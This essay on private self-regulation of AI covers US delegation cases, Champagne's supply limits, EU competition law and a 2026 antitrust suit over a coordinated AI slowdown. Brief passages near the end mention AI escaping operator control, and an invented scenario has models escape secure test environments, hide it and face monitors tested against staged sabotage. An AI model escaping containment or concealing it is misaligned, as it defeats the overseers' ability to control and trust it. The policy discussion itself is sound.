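A 1935 US law let the producers of most of the country's coal, together with the miners' representatives, set binding hours and wages for the rest of the industry. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court called this legislative delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because it gave some companies power over their competitors. Under a 1937 law, boards of producers could propose minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, reject or modify them. The court upheld this scheme in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) because the producers worked under the commission's authority.

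An AI body would resemble the first coal law's arrangement if its rules bound every developer without government approval, and the second's if it proposed rules to an agency with full power to change them. The difficult cases are in between, where an agency can reject a rule but cannot change it.

Courts have considered one of these powers, the power to change a private body's rules, in cases about horseracing. In 2020 Congress created a private authority to write safety and anti-doping rules for racehorses. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to approve any rule that was consistent with the law, even if it thought the rule unwise. In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit appeals court held that this arrangement was unconstitutional. Within six weeks Congress gave the FTC the power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules, much like the SEC's power over FINRA. The Sixth Circuit then upheld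 the amended law, and in 2024 the Fifth and Eighth Circuits also upheld its rule-making provisions.

The Fifth Circuit still objected to the private authority's power to investigate and punish people, while the other two courts did not. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside the Fifth and Eighth Circuits' rulings and told them to reconsider. More than a year later, Frazier still treats the constitutional objections as unresolved.

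The horseracing cases raise a slight doubt about whether FERC has enough power over NERC's standards, since it cannot amend them. But FERC must decide whether each standard is in the public interest, a much broader question than the FTC originally had to answer. Congress could avoid this doubt for an AI supervisor by giving it the power to amend standards, even if the supervisor rarely used it.

The power to punish firms raises a separate problem. FINRA tried to expel the brokerage Alpine Securities through a fast procedure. The Exchange Act lets a firm appeal to the SEC, but the appeal does not automatically suspend the penalty, so Alpine could have gone out of business before any government official reviewed its case. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit held that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district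 court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner piece.

The AI equivalent of expulsion would be a private body's order to keep a model off the market. Under the reasoning in *Alpine*, a federal agency would probably have to confirm the order before it took effect. That could take months, and the developer might meanwhile release a dangerous model. Congress could address this by banning release before approval, or by letting the agency impose a short emergency ban.

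The Washington Legal Foundation, a conservative legal group, argues that no amount of supervision would be enough, because people who enforce federal law must hold office under the Constitution's Appointments Clause. That usually means nomination by the president and confirmation by the Senate. FINRA's staff do not hold such office, and an AI regulator's staff would not either. The group made this argument to a court in July 2026 in a case against the SEC. If the argument succeeds, an SRO could still draft standards and run tests, but federal officials would have to do the enforcement.

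### Control and speed

More government control makes an SRO legally safer, but it adds the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation is supposed to avoid. Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, regards this as the central difficulty with a FINRA for AI. In the abstract of a related academic paper, he warns of "recurring failure modes" in the history of supervised self-regulation (Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026).

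The three rules followed above give some idea of where the time goes. The times are in months and rounded.

| Rule | Industry body's draft | Authority's decision or redraft | Preparation before it took effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA's rule on risky brokerages | 18 | 8 | 5 | 32 |
| NERC's substation standard | 3 | 6 | 10 | 19 |
| Australian messaging standard | 12 | 15 | 6 | 32 |

Government control was not always the main cause of delay, though three rules are a small sample and their subjects differ a good deal. FINRA took longer to draft its rule than the SEC took to approve it, and NERC was quickest when FERC had set a deadline. Without outside pressure, an industry body has no particular reason to move quickly on a rule that its members dislike.

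Even so, all three processes are too slow for AI. NERC's standard took 19 months even with senators pressing for it, and developers could release several generations of frontier models in that time. If the law named particular tests, they might be obsolete by the time it took effect.

The SEC's procedures suggest a partial solution. The law lets a rule take effect at once if the SEC thinks this is necessary to protect investors, and FINRA must then promptly submit it for ordinary review. An AI law could do the same for urgent changes that tighten a standard, while changes that relax one would wait for full approval. A strict rule can be used to shut out a rival, so the supervisor would need to review it quickly and let the temporary version lapse after, say, 90 days. Routine updates to test questions could take effect on filing, as FINRA's interpretations do.

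### Several bodies instead of one

Frazier would prefer to divide the work among several private evaluation bodies, each chartered by Congress and overseen by a federal agency with expertise in its subject. A body for cyberattacks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and one for biological risks to the Department of Health and Human Services. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would decide which models the scheme covered and set a minimum standard for all the evaluators.

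He would also divide the work by how coercive it is. Private bodies would write tests, carry them out and audit companies. An agency would decide whether to fine a developer, demand its records or stop a release, or would promptly review such decisions before they took effect. This part of the proposal is convincing because it fits the *Alpine* decision and would survive a ruling that only properly appointed officials can enforce federal law.

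Dividing evaluation by subject is harder to judge. A health agency would be better than a new general regulator at deciding whether a laboratory task is dangerous, and several evaluators would be less likely to all miss the same problem. Frazier acknowledges that companies might seek out the most lenient evaluator, so he wants a common minimum standard. However, a developer could hardly choose the subject on which its model is evaluated, because a single frontier model may be able to write software exploits and also help with biology.

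Such a model would need every body's approval, so its release would have to wait for the slowest body. If three bodies each finished within 30 days 80% of the time, independently of one another, all three would finish on time for only about half of models (0.8³ ≈ 51%). Each body would also need its own access to the model and its own experts, and there are already too few people who can do this work.

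Some risks also have no obvious agency to oversee them. Frazier lists loss of control over an AI system among the main dangers, but his two examples of specialised bodies deal with cybersecurity and biology. No existing department has long experience with software that resists or evades its operators. If Congress created specialised bodies only where it had agencies to supervise them, it could leave developers to manage this risk on their own.

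## How Champagne limits supply

Every July, Champagne's growers and houses agree in the Comité Champagne on how much wine the region may make for sale from the coming harvest. INAO has no vote on this limit. French ministers then make the limit binding on every grower, cooperative and merchant in the region.

### The ceiling, the marketable yield and the reserve

The specification sets a fixed ceiling of 15,500 kilograms of grapes per hectare. Each year the Comité sets a much lower *marketable yield*, the weight of grapes per hectare that producers may make into champagne for sale from that year's harvest. A grower who picks more than the marketable yield but stays under the ceiling can put the extra wine into the *reserve*. Decanter explains that this wine stays in tanks, and producers may not bottle it as champagne until the Comité's rules allow it.

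The Comité also limits the reserve, and in 2023 it raised the limit from the equivalent of 8,000 kilograms per hectare to 10,000, according to Stone's *Everything you need to know about the current Champagne yield*. A full reserve therefore holds about one harvest.

Suppose a grower with one hectare picked 12,000 kilograms in 2025, when the marketable yield was 9,000. The other 3,000 could go into the reserve if there was room. If the reserve already held 8,000, only 2,000 would fit, and the last 1,000 could not become champagne. In 2026 the marketable yield was 8,800. If the same grower picked only 7,000 kilograms that year, the reserve could supply the missing 1,800 and would still hold 8,200. A neighbour with the same harvest but an empty reserve would have only 7,000.

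Since 2022, growers in the neighbour's position have received a credit for the wine they could not supply. They can use it to make up those sales over the next three years, as they refill their reserves (The Drinks Business, *Champagne agrees big yield increase for 2022 harvest* (2022)).

The Comité can also release wine from the reserve for everyone at once. In 2015 it allowed 10,000 kilograms per hectare from the harvest and another 500 from the reserve the following February, according to Wine-Searcher's *Champagne Yields Lowest in a Decade* (2015). Growers can also release wine from the reserve if they pull up vines in a control zone for flavescence dorée, an infectious vine disease, and leave the land empty for two seasons. They can release the equivalent of 9,000 kilograms per hectare each February for four years, under the decision in the French Ministry of Agriculture's *Avis portant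 extension d'un accord interprofessionnel* (2025). This replaces part of the income from the lost vines, which gives growers less reason to hide the disease.

### The decision of July 2025

The French Ministry of Agriculture published the decision that set the 2025 limit. According to the decision, the region would hold stocks equal to 4.8 years of sales on 31 July 2025, a level at which the usual Champagne model is "inoperative". Growers and houses therefore committed to gradually reducing stocks to 4.2 years of sales, after which the model would work again. The limit's stated aim is a secure and stable supply, and the decision does not mention prices.

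The houses normally calculate the marketable yield from existing stocks and a six-year sales forecast, aiming for 4.2 years of stock. David Chatillon, who leads the houses, explained that this method was "inoperative" in 2025 because it produced a yield too low for many growers to live on, so the two sides negotiated a number instead (Vinetur, 2025).

The agreed number will not reduce stocks quickly. It corresponded to about 258 million bottles, against forecast sales of 270 million, so stocks would fall by about 12 million bottles a year. The region held 1.28 billion bottles, or 4.8 years of sales at the current rate. Reducing that to 4.2 years would mean removing about 160 million bottles, which would take about 13 years.

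Ministers approved the limit on 1 December, more than three months after the harvest officially opened. If they had refused, they could still have let growers sell wine held in the reserve, but they could not have recovered any grapes left on the vines. State approval is therefore a weaker check on the supply limit than on a production rule. The trade follows the limit before it becomes compulsory, so an official who objects in the autumn is too late to prevent most of its effects.

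### Limits and sales since 2020

The table converts each limit into bottles using 1.2 kilograms of grapes per bottle and 34,300 hectares of vines, as assumed in Harpers' *Champagne announces yield adjustment for 2026 harvest* (2026). The average price is the trade's pre-tax revenue divided by the number of bottles it shipped.

| Year | Marketable yield (kg per hectare) | Equivalent in bottles (millions) | Bottles shipped that year (millions) | Revenue (€ billion) | Average price |
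|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 8,000 | 229 | 244 | 4.2 | €17.20 |
| 2021 | 10,000 | 286 | 320 | 5.5 | €17.20 |
| 2022 | 12,000 | 343 | 326 | 6.3 | €19.30 |
| 2023 | 11,400 | 326 | 299 | 6.2 | €20.70 |
| 2024 | 10,000 | 286 | 271 | 5.8 | €21.40 |
| 2025 | 9,000 | 257 | 266 | 5.7 | €21.40 |
| 2026 | 8,800 | 252 | 174 (to September) | – | – |

The revenue figures come from The Drinks Business' *Why Champagne performed better in 2025 than the figures suggest*. The shipment figures come from Wine Intelligence's *Economic and market pressures keep Champagne shipments low in 2026* (2026) for 2022, Comité Champagne's *Les chiffres clés du Champagne* (2024) for 2023, and Lui's *Champagne 2026* (2026) for 2026.

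### How a smaller supply can raise revenue

Producers can earn more by selling less if buyers don't react much to the price. Economists measure this reaction by the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage change in sales when the price rises by 1%. Suppose the elasticity for champagne is −0.5, so that a 1% price rise cuts sales by half a percent. If producers sell 2% less, the price rises by about 4% (−2% ÷ −0.5). Their revenue therefore rises by about 2% (0.98 × 1.04 ≈ 1.02).

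That gain would be about €110 million on the 2025 revenue of €5.7 billion, and producers would also save the cost of making about 5 million bottles. Buyers would pay about €220 million more for the champagne they still bought.

The elasticity of −0.5 is an assumption. At −2, the same cut would raise the price by 1% and reduce revenue by 1%. A cut raises revenue only when sales respond less than proportionally to the price. That is more likely over a few months than over several years, when shops and drinkers have time to switch. Katanich (2026), in *Why a 50% harvest collapse won't leave shelves short of Champagne*, points out that prosecco and crémant could gain market share if champagne stayed scarce.

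A single grower cannot raise revenue by selling less, because one small producer's sales hardly affect the price. If the others sold less, each grower would still do best by selling as much as possible, so an informal promise to limit sales would probably fail.

### Did the recent cuts raise prices?

The average price per bottle rose by 11% between 2022 and 2025, while the limit on marketable yield fell by a quarter. The timing suggests that the lower limit didn't cause most of the price increase. About two-thirds of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, when the limit was still generous. From 2023 to 2025, the limit fell by 21% and the price rose by only about 3%.

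In 2023 and 2024, the limit also allowed the region to make more champagne than it sold. The limit fell below sales only in 2025, and under the rules on bottling and ageing, wine from that harvest can't be sold until spring 2027. The cellars held nearly five years of stock, so a house that wanted to sell more in 2024 or 2025 could easily have done so.

The fall in revenue is even harder to reconcile with a restriction on supply. If demand had stayed the same and the elasticity was −0.5, the 18% fall in shipments after 2022 would have pushed the price up by more than a third and raised revenue. Instead, revenue fell by almost 10%. The champagne group Maison Pommery & Associés (2026) puts the region's fall in value in 2025 at about 3%, slightly more than the fall in volume. Vinetur's *US and Italy drive Champagne shipments lower* (2026) reports that export revenue fell by 4.5% while the number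 of bottles exported fell by less than 1%, so the average export price fell by almost 4%.

The simplest explanation is that people wanted less champagne and the Comité reduced the limit afterwards. Even the rise in the stock ratio partly reflects falling sales, since the 1.28 billion bottles in stock in July 2025 would have lasted only 4.3 years at the 2023 rate of sales. The price increases have other plausible causes, including general inflation and the cost of grapes. Vinetur's *Champagne shipments fall to two-decade low as producers brace for prolonged slump* notes that the bottles now on sale came from 2021 and 2022, when grape prices surged.

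The cuts may still have prevented a fall in grape prices, which average figures cannot show. Without the cuts, growers would have had more grapes to sell to houses that already had too much wine, and the price of grapes would probably have fallen. In 2025, a federation of independent growers asked for cheaper grapes instead of a lower limit. The cuts may also raise prices later, if demand recovers when the small vintages of 2025 and 2026 go on sale.

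### The reserve as insurance

Frost and disease cut Champagne's 2021 harvest to 7,274 kilograms per hectare, one of the smallest on record and well below the marketable yield of 10,000. If every grower had held enough wine in reserve, releases could have supplied the difference, about 78 million bottles. Shipments still reached 320 million bottles in 2021 and 326 million in 2022, mostly from ordinary cellar stocks of earlier harvests. The reserve let houses keep bottling in 2022, which protected sales a few years later.

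Storing wine also makes buyers pay more, though the increase is smaller than when supply is restricted. Suppose the region normally sells 100 bottles at €20. It harvests enough for 110 one year and 90 the next, and each 1% change in supply moves the price in the opposite direction by 2% of its normal level. Without a reserve, producers sell 110 bottles at €16 and then 90 at €24, for a total of €3,920. If they move ten bottles from the good year to the bad one, they sell 100 at €20 in both years and take in €4,000. Buyers pay 2% more for the same 200 bottles, but the price stays steady.

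Whether the Champagne system stores wine or restricts its supply therefore depends on whether the surplus is eventually sold. Figures from The Drinks Business allow a rough test. Across the 12 harvests from 2010 to 2021, the limits allowed growers to sell an average of 10,550 kilograms of grapes per hectare, slightly more than the 10,411 they picked. This looks much more like storage than restriction, but it isn't conclusive, because the harvest figures may leave out grapes that growers left on the vines when they had nowhere to put the wine. That seems most likely in 2020, when the Comité set the lowest limit of the period during the pandemic.

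The 2026 harvest is another test of the reserve as insurance. The Comité set the limit of 8,800 kilograms in July, before it knew how much damage frost, heat and drought had done, and growers then picked about 7,000. Vonk (2026), in *Champagne Harvest 2026*, calls the limit a ceiling that nobody reached and argues that the weather, not the Comité, reduced the vintage. This is true of the grapes picked, but the limit still restricts how much wine growers can take from the reserve, since they can only make up the difference between 7,000 and 8,800 kilograms.

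On average they would need about 62 million kilograms to do so. The region as a whole has more than enough, with 260 million kilograms in reserve in 2025, according to Comité Champagne. But each grower relies on their own reserve, and two bad years close together can empty it. Drappier, a house in the Aube, told Stone that frost and mildew had seriously depleted its reserves in 2024 and that the 2025 harvest only partly rebuilt them. Lui reports that growers without reserves, especially those in the same area, were the most exposed in 2026.

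Owners of reserve wine also don't have to use it, and buyers have no right to it, even though the reserve was set up to keep markets supplied. Toubart, the growers' leader, said that some owners might prefer to keep the wine for future blends "or bottle a little less" (de La Hamaide, *Champagne makers to draw on reserves after heatwaves shrink harvest*).

### Who gains, growers or houses?

In 2025 the houses wanted a limit of around 8,000 kilograms per hectare, and the growers reportedly wanted at least 10,000. They settled on 9,000, according to The Drinks Business' *Champagne restricts yields to lowest level since Covid* (2025).

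Their positions follow from what they sell. Growers who sell grapes earn money by weight, but tending a hectare of vines costs them nearly as much when the limit is lower. When the limit fell from 10,000 kilograms per hectare to 9,000, the grape price would have had to rise by 11% to keep their income from that harvest the same, and by 36% to make up for the whole fall since 2022. A grower who puts the surplus in the reserve may earn something from it later, but has to pay for the tanks now.

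A house with large stocks needs few new grapes, so it saves money by buying fewer, and the bottles in its cellars become more valuable if the region makes less new wine. Houses therefore seem to gain more than growers from a cut when sales are weak. In a shortage, growers who still have something to sell have the advantage. Because the two sides have an equal vote, either can block the other's preferred number, and the growers used this power in 2025 to get more than the houses' formula would have given them.

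The independent growers, who make and sell their own champagne, have the strongest complaint. Their federation wanted a limit of 10,500 kilograms per hectare in 2025, and its president, Christine Sévillano, warned that some businesses might struggle below 9,500. A grower whose sales are rising faces the same limit per hectare as a house with too much stock, and can expand only by buying more land or other people's grapes. The trade asked the government to raise the amount of grapes growers may buy in from the usual 5% of their harvest to 15%, and Vonk reports that an order of August 2026 allowed this for the 2026 season. Sévillano objected that growers should be free to produce what they can sell. Many of their customers also choose them because they grow their own grapes.

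Drinkers have no vote in the Comité, but they can buy another sparkling wine, and Chatillon has said that champagne "is not a necessity".

### The legal shelter

EU competition law normally prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit production. Article 167 of Regulation 1308/2013, the EU's main law on agricultural markets, makes an exception for wine. It lets a member state regulate the supply of wine, including through decisions of a recognised trade body that brings growers and buyers together. Ministers cited the article when they approved a change to the reserve in December 2023, as the French Ministry of Agriculture's *Avis portant extension d'une décision du 19 juillet 2023* (2023) shows.

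The exception applies only if the rules are proportionate to the aim of stabilising the market and the state publishes them. The rules can't apply to sales after the first one, or withhold "an excessive proportion" of a vintage. The Comité can decide how many kilograms growers may sell, but its rules can't fix prices, even as guidance or a recommendation.

Decisions about how much to sell and what to charge are not entirely separate. If the elasticity were −0.5, and everyone knew it, an agreement to sell 2% less would be an agreement to charge 4% more. In practice, nobody knows the elasticity that precisely, and each house still sets its own prices and can undercut the others. The ban on price-fixing preserves that competition, but the trade can still influence the general level of prices.

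Without such an exception, a minister's approval gave little protection to makers of cognac, the brandy from western France. Their trade body, the BNIC, was much like the Comité Champagne, with equal groups of growers and dealers and a government commissioner at its meetings. In November 1980 the two groups agreed on minimum prices for wine, spirits and cognac, and a ministerial decree made the agreement compulsory. A dealer named Clair then bought about 146 hectolitres of spirits for less than the minimum. The BNIC sued him, and he replied that the agreement broke European competition law.

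The BNIC argued that it was a public body and that only the state had made a binding decision. In the Court of Justice's *Opinion of Advocate General* (1984), the court's adviser rejected this because growers and dealers had settled the prices in their own commercial interest before the minister acted. The French finance minister had refused to approve the 1982–83 agreement, apparently because the prices were too high. The adviser thought this supported the same conclusion, since the minister could only refuse what the trade had already agreed. In *BNIC v Clair* (1985), the court held that the minimum price was subject to the ban on agreements between competitors, despite the decree.

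A second cognac case, *Bureau national interprofessionnel du cognac v Yves Aubert* (1987), concerned limits on quantity that were very close to Champagne's. The BNIC had set one quota per hectare for spirits to be sold and another for spirits to be stored, and a ministerial order had made both compulsory. The BNIC sued a winegrower, Yves Aubert, for a levy of 7,916 francs because he had exceeded his quota. It pointed to stagnant sales, growing stocks and the 63,000 winegrowers who depended on the trade. The Court of Justice replied that these facts might have supported a request to the European Commission for an exemption, but that the BNIC had never made one.

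The court found that the quotas tended to "freeze the existing situation" by penalising any producer who expanded, which is essentially Sévillano's complaint about Champagne. It held that the agreement was illegal and that France had broken its treaty obligations by making it compulsory. The agricultural rules did not apply because European law classed spirits as industrial products. AI models aren't agricultural products either, so in the EU a minister's signature would not be enough to protect a similar agreement among AI developers.

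## Coordinated slowdowns of AI development and competition law

An agreement among AI developers to slow down can both prevent harm and restrict output. If four companies all wait three months before training a more powerful model, their safety researchers gain three months to work, but their customers wait three months longer for a better product. AI developers have no exemption from competition law like the one for Champagne's supply limit. In September 2026, four American subscribers sued over an alleged agreement to slow down.

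### From a clause to a lawsuit

In July, Hassabis published a plan for a federally overseen standards body. If the danger became serious enough, the body's work could extend to "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs if deemed necessary". He did not say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary, or what would end it.

On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the signatories acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" their work. The letter's addressee matters legally because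 American antitrust law generally lets competitors lobby the government together, even for a law that would limit competition.

On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs quote his call for "industry-wide coordination" that would let the leading labs slow down "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Amodei saw the legal difficulty and wanted the government to mediate the labs' discussions, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

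Dario Amodei's rivals replied to his essay the same day. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour. Sam Altman agreed and committed OpenAI to the first step of the plan, and Demis Hassabis called the essay the right path forward. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before starting. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

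Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* on 18 September in a federal court in northern California. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on behalf of all paying subscribers in the country. They want triple damages and a court order against the alleged agreement.

AI companies also asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption. Senator Josh Hawley had recently told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to one. In October the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep rivals out (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Law360 describes the proposed exemption as broad enough to allow a coordinated slowdown. If so, the companies were asking for much more than the waiver for conversations that Amodei had suggested a few weeks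 earlier.

The lawsuit is at an early stage. By 3 October the plaintiffs had served all four companies, whose responses were due on 14 and 15 October. The first case conference is on 23 December. No court had certified the class by early October, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

### The plaintiffs' argument

The case depends on five premises.

1. The four companies compete with one another.
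2. They agreed to slow the rate at which their models improve.
3. Improvement is part of what subscribers pay for, so an agreement to slow it restricts output and quality.
4. Subscribers are therefore paying too much.
5. No law exempts the agreement, and good intentions do not excuse it.

The first is hardly in dispute. For the second, the plaintiffs rely on press reports and the executives' public statements. They have no leaked emails, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

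An agreement can be illegal even if the parties make it openly. In 2006 the FTC brought a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a public call with investors to invite its only rival to end a price war. But a company can agree with an essay without agreeing to do anything. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have to allege facts that make an actual agreement plausible, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. The September statements don't specify how much anyone would slow down, or how the others would know if a company broke its commitment.

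The evidence is weakest against SpaceXAI. Executives of the other three companies signed the July letter, and Lehane's weeks of joint work involved only those three, so the claim against Musk's company seems to depend mainly on his post.

The plaintiffs also treat Amodei's remark about a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were colluding. This seems unfair, since a careful company would ask for permission first, and fewer companies will ask if courts hold the request against them. Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption helps the plaintiffs more, but he wanted to begin "the work of providing this confidence", which could mean shared safety tests rather than slower training.

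The third premise is fairly strong, because competition authorities have treated agreements to hold back technology as illegal before. In 1969 the US Department of Justice accused the largest American carmakers of agreeing to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled without admitting it. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although the companies had not fixed any prices. (Daimler reported the cartel and escaped a fine.)

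In both cases the carmakers' restraint made the public less safe, whereas an AI slowdown is meant to make the public safer. Stan notes that the plaintiffs don't allege the safety concerns are fake. Safety can also be part of a product's quality. For example, someone who lets an AI agent read and answer their email might prefer a better-behaved model in June to a more capable one in March.

The loss to subscribers is the hardest part to prove. Their monthly price has not gone up, so the plaintiffs claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge", meaning that customers pay the same price for a worse product than competition would have given them. Suppose a subscription costs $20 a month, but the slower-improving model would sell for only $18 in a competitive market. Ten million subscribers would then overpay by $240 million in a year, and triple damages would be $720 million. The $18 figure is hard to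 establish because nobody can observe how good the model would have been without the agreement.

The plaintiffs concede that the slowdown has not yet affected any product, but argue that it has already changed the companies' incentives to invest and release models. That may be enough for a court order, which requires only a threatened loss, but damages require an actual loss. In November, Kinniment and colleagues at METR still reported that AI capabilities relevant to research were "improving rapidly".

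The plaintiffs have a strong precedent for arguing that safety motives do not excuse a restraint on competition in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers' society had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that the lowest bidder might build something unsafe. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous and told the society to take that argument to Congress.

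Informal government approval would not protect the companies much either. In the 1930s, American oil companies bought up surplus gasoline to support its price, and said that federal officials had known and approved. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that such approval gave them no immunity. The European Court of Justice later reached a similar conclusion about the cognac trade in *BNIC v Clair*.

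The engineers' case creates a problem for pauses that would benefit the public. Suppose a three-month pause costs subscribers $240 million and reduces the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by a tenth of a percentage point. The expected benefit is $1 billion, so the pause is worth having. But most of that benefit goes to people who are not customers, and a court following the engineers' case probably could not weigh it against the subscribers' loss. Congress could weigh the two, as could an agency acting under a law that required it to.

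The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to the companies jointly asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that it would be dangerous to leave AI safety to "private self-serving agreements". He has a point about who should decide, but his argument is a weaker reason to stop the companies from cooperating on safety while Congress does nothing.

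### Existing law, guidance or an exemption

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow AI for safety needed special protection. It published their answers, without names, on 17 November as *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but thought government guidance would be useful.

Some experts thought that existing law was enough. Courts judge most cooperation between competitors under the "rule of reason", which weighs its harms and benefits to competition. Companies that share reports of dangerous incidents or agree on a common test have a good chance of passing, because each can still develop its models as quickly as it likes. One expert suggested that a standards organisation could do such work within current law. A 2004 law limits the damages some standards bodies face, provided they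 notify the government, but it does not protect the companies that take part.

Another expert warned that standards bodies also have "a long history" of misusing safety. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to attend the standards association's annual meeting, where attendees rejected plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. A plastic conduit manufacturer sued, and the Supreme Court upheld its win in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988).

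Guidance could take the form of a business review letter. A company describes what it plans to do, and the Department of Justice says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The FTC can issue similar advisory opinions. Either agency could tell AI developers, for example, that they may exchange test results but not launch dates. The main weakness is that the letter does not stop private plaintiffs from suing. The four subscribers could have filed the same lawsuit even if the department had approved every conversation between the companies.

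One expert preferred guidance because an agency can easily amend or withdraw it. The expert was also uneasy about letting safety benefits offset harm to competition, because companies could then ask for the same treatment for other worthy causes. This is a serious objection to letting antitrust officials decide how fast AI should develop, but it doesn't apply to a safety agency that Congress has set up to make that decision.

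A statute could protect the companies from private lawsuits too. The experts mostly distrusted Congress to write a good statute, and only one expert was clearly willing to consider an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (*Washington Monthly*), call the companies' request "a ruse" and favour finding a structure for safety talks until Washington has better leadership. Their suspicion seems justified for a broad exemption, which would let the companies agree to slow down for almost any reason. It is much less persuasive against a waiver that covers only the exchange of safety information with an official present, because such a waiver would do little to help a cartel.

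Even a well-supervised exemption can protect a bad agreement. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that stockbrokers' fixed commissions were immune from antitrust law because the SEC had the power to review them. The SEC had abolished fixed commissions only weeks earlier.

The US government could also use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president approve voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. A government representative chairs the meetings, and the agreement expires within five years unless the government renews it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency set up such an agreement in 2020 so that companies could coordinate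 supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

These safeguards would suit AI safety talks well, and the president would not need a new act of Congress. The law's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so it could plausibly cover cyberattacks. But presidents have mostly used the law to increase production, and a court might doubt that it allows companies to slow down the development of their products. The administration would also have to sponsor the agreement, and it has called a similar request "moat-digging".

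Another of the Chamber's experts thought regulation before release was the best policy, because the major developers had shown that their own incentives would not make AI safe. Such regulation would remove most of the antitrust problem, because if a government lawfully orders every developer to stop, the companies don't need to agree with each other to do so.

### How to tell a safety pause from a cartel

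Amodei's argument for coordination also applies to Champagne growers, because a grower who sells less alone loses income, much as a developer that pauses alone loses customers to its rivals. Probably no company can afford to slow down by itself, but that can't show that a slowdown is for safety, because members of any cartel could say the same.

Champagne's yield limit is openly set to balance the market, whereas a safety pause should, at least officially, respond to evidence about danger. If AI developers extended a pause because they had spare computing capacity or were losing money, they would be managing the market as Champagne does, but without the legal permission that Champagne has.

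If companies agreed only to delay releases, they could keep training models and hold them back, much as Champagne producers hold wine in reserve. Unlike stored wine, an unreleased model can still do harm, so such an agreement would leave much of the danger in place while giving the companies most of the benefits of a cartel.

Four questions help to separate the two kinds of agreement. They are not a legal standard, although competition lawyers would ask something similar.

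- Who decides when the slowdown starts and ends?
- Will a stated safety condition end it?
- Do the companies discuss prices, customers or launch dates?
- Does it bind new companies more tightly than established ones?

The last question is hard because a rule can apply equally to everyone and still protect the leader. Suppose the leading company's best model scores 100 on a capability measure and a newcomer's scores 50. If nobody may exceed 100, the leader has to stop and the newcomer can catch up. If nobody may improve by more than 5% a month and both companies improve at that rate, the newcomer takes about 14 months to reach 100, by which time the leader is at about 200. The quotas that the Court of Justice rejected in the second cognac case had a similar effect.

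Amodei's essay called for limits on the "rate" of AI progress, so this distinction could matter a good deal. Limiting the rate can be justified because sudden jumps in capability are hard to prepare for, but the limit could apply only to models beyond the present frontier. Hassabis's plan is better here because it exempts all models below the frontier, including those of startups and universities. It is vaguer about who would order a slowdown and what would end it. The public statements quoted in the lawsuit don't settle those points either and leave the decision largely to the companies.

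### Two invented pauses

In the first example, a federal agency finds that two companies' newest models have escaped from secure test environments and tried to hide it. Congress has authorized the agency to order a temporary halt, so the agency bans all training runs above a certain size for 90 days. Each company sends its data to the agency separately. If the companies need to meet, an agency lawyer attends and stops them from discussing commercial subjects.

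A company can start training again before the halt ends if its monitoring system catches at least 95 of 100 acts of sabotage staged by the agency's testers, even if its rivals are still failing this test. The agency can extend the halt only by publishing new evidence. New developers face the same size limit and can take the same test.

In the second example, the chief executives of the four largest developers meet privately after a frightening accident. They agree that each company will release only one major model per year until "society is ready". They compare calendars so that no two launches fall in the same month, and promise not to offer discounts to one another's business customers. Before a new developer can release a comparable model, it must get a certificate from a committee of the four, which takes about a year. All four keep training new models internally.

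| Test | Agency's halt | Chief executives' agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An agency, under a law | The four companies |
| What ends it | Passing a specified test, or 90 days without new evidence | Society being "ready" |
| Commercial discussions | None | Launch dates and discounts |
| Treatment of entrants | Same limit and same test | A year's wait for rivals' permission |

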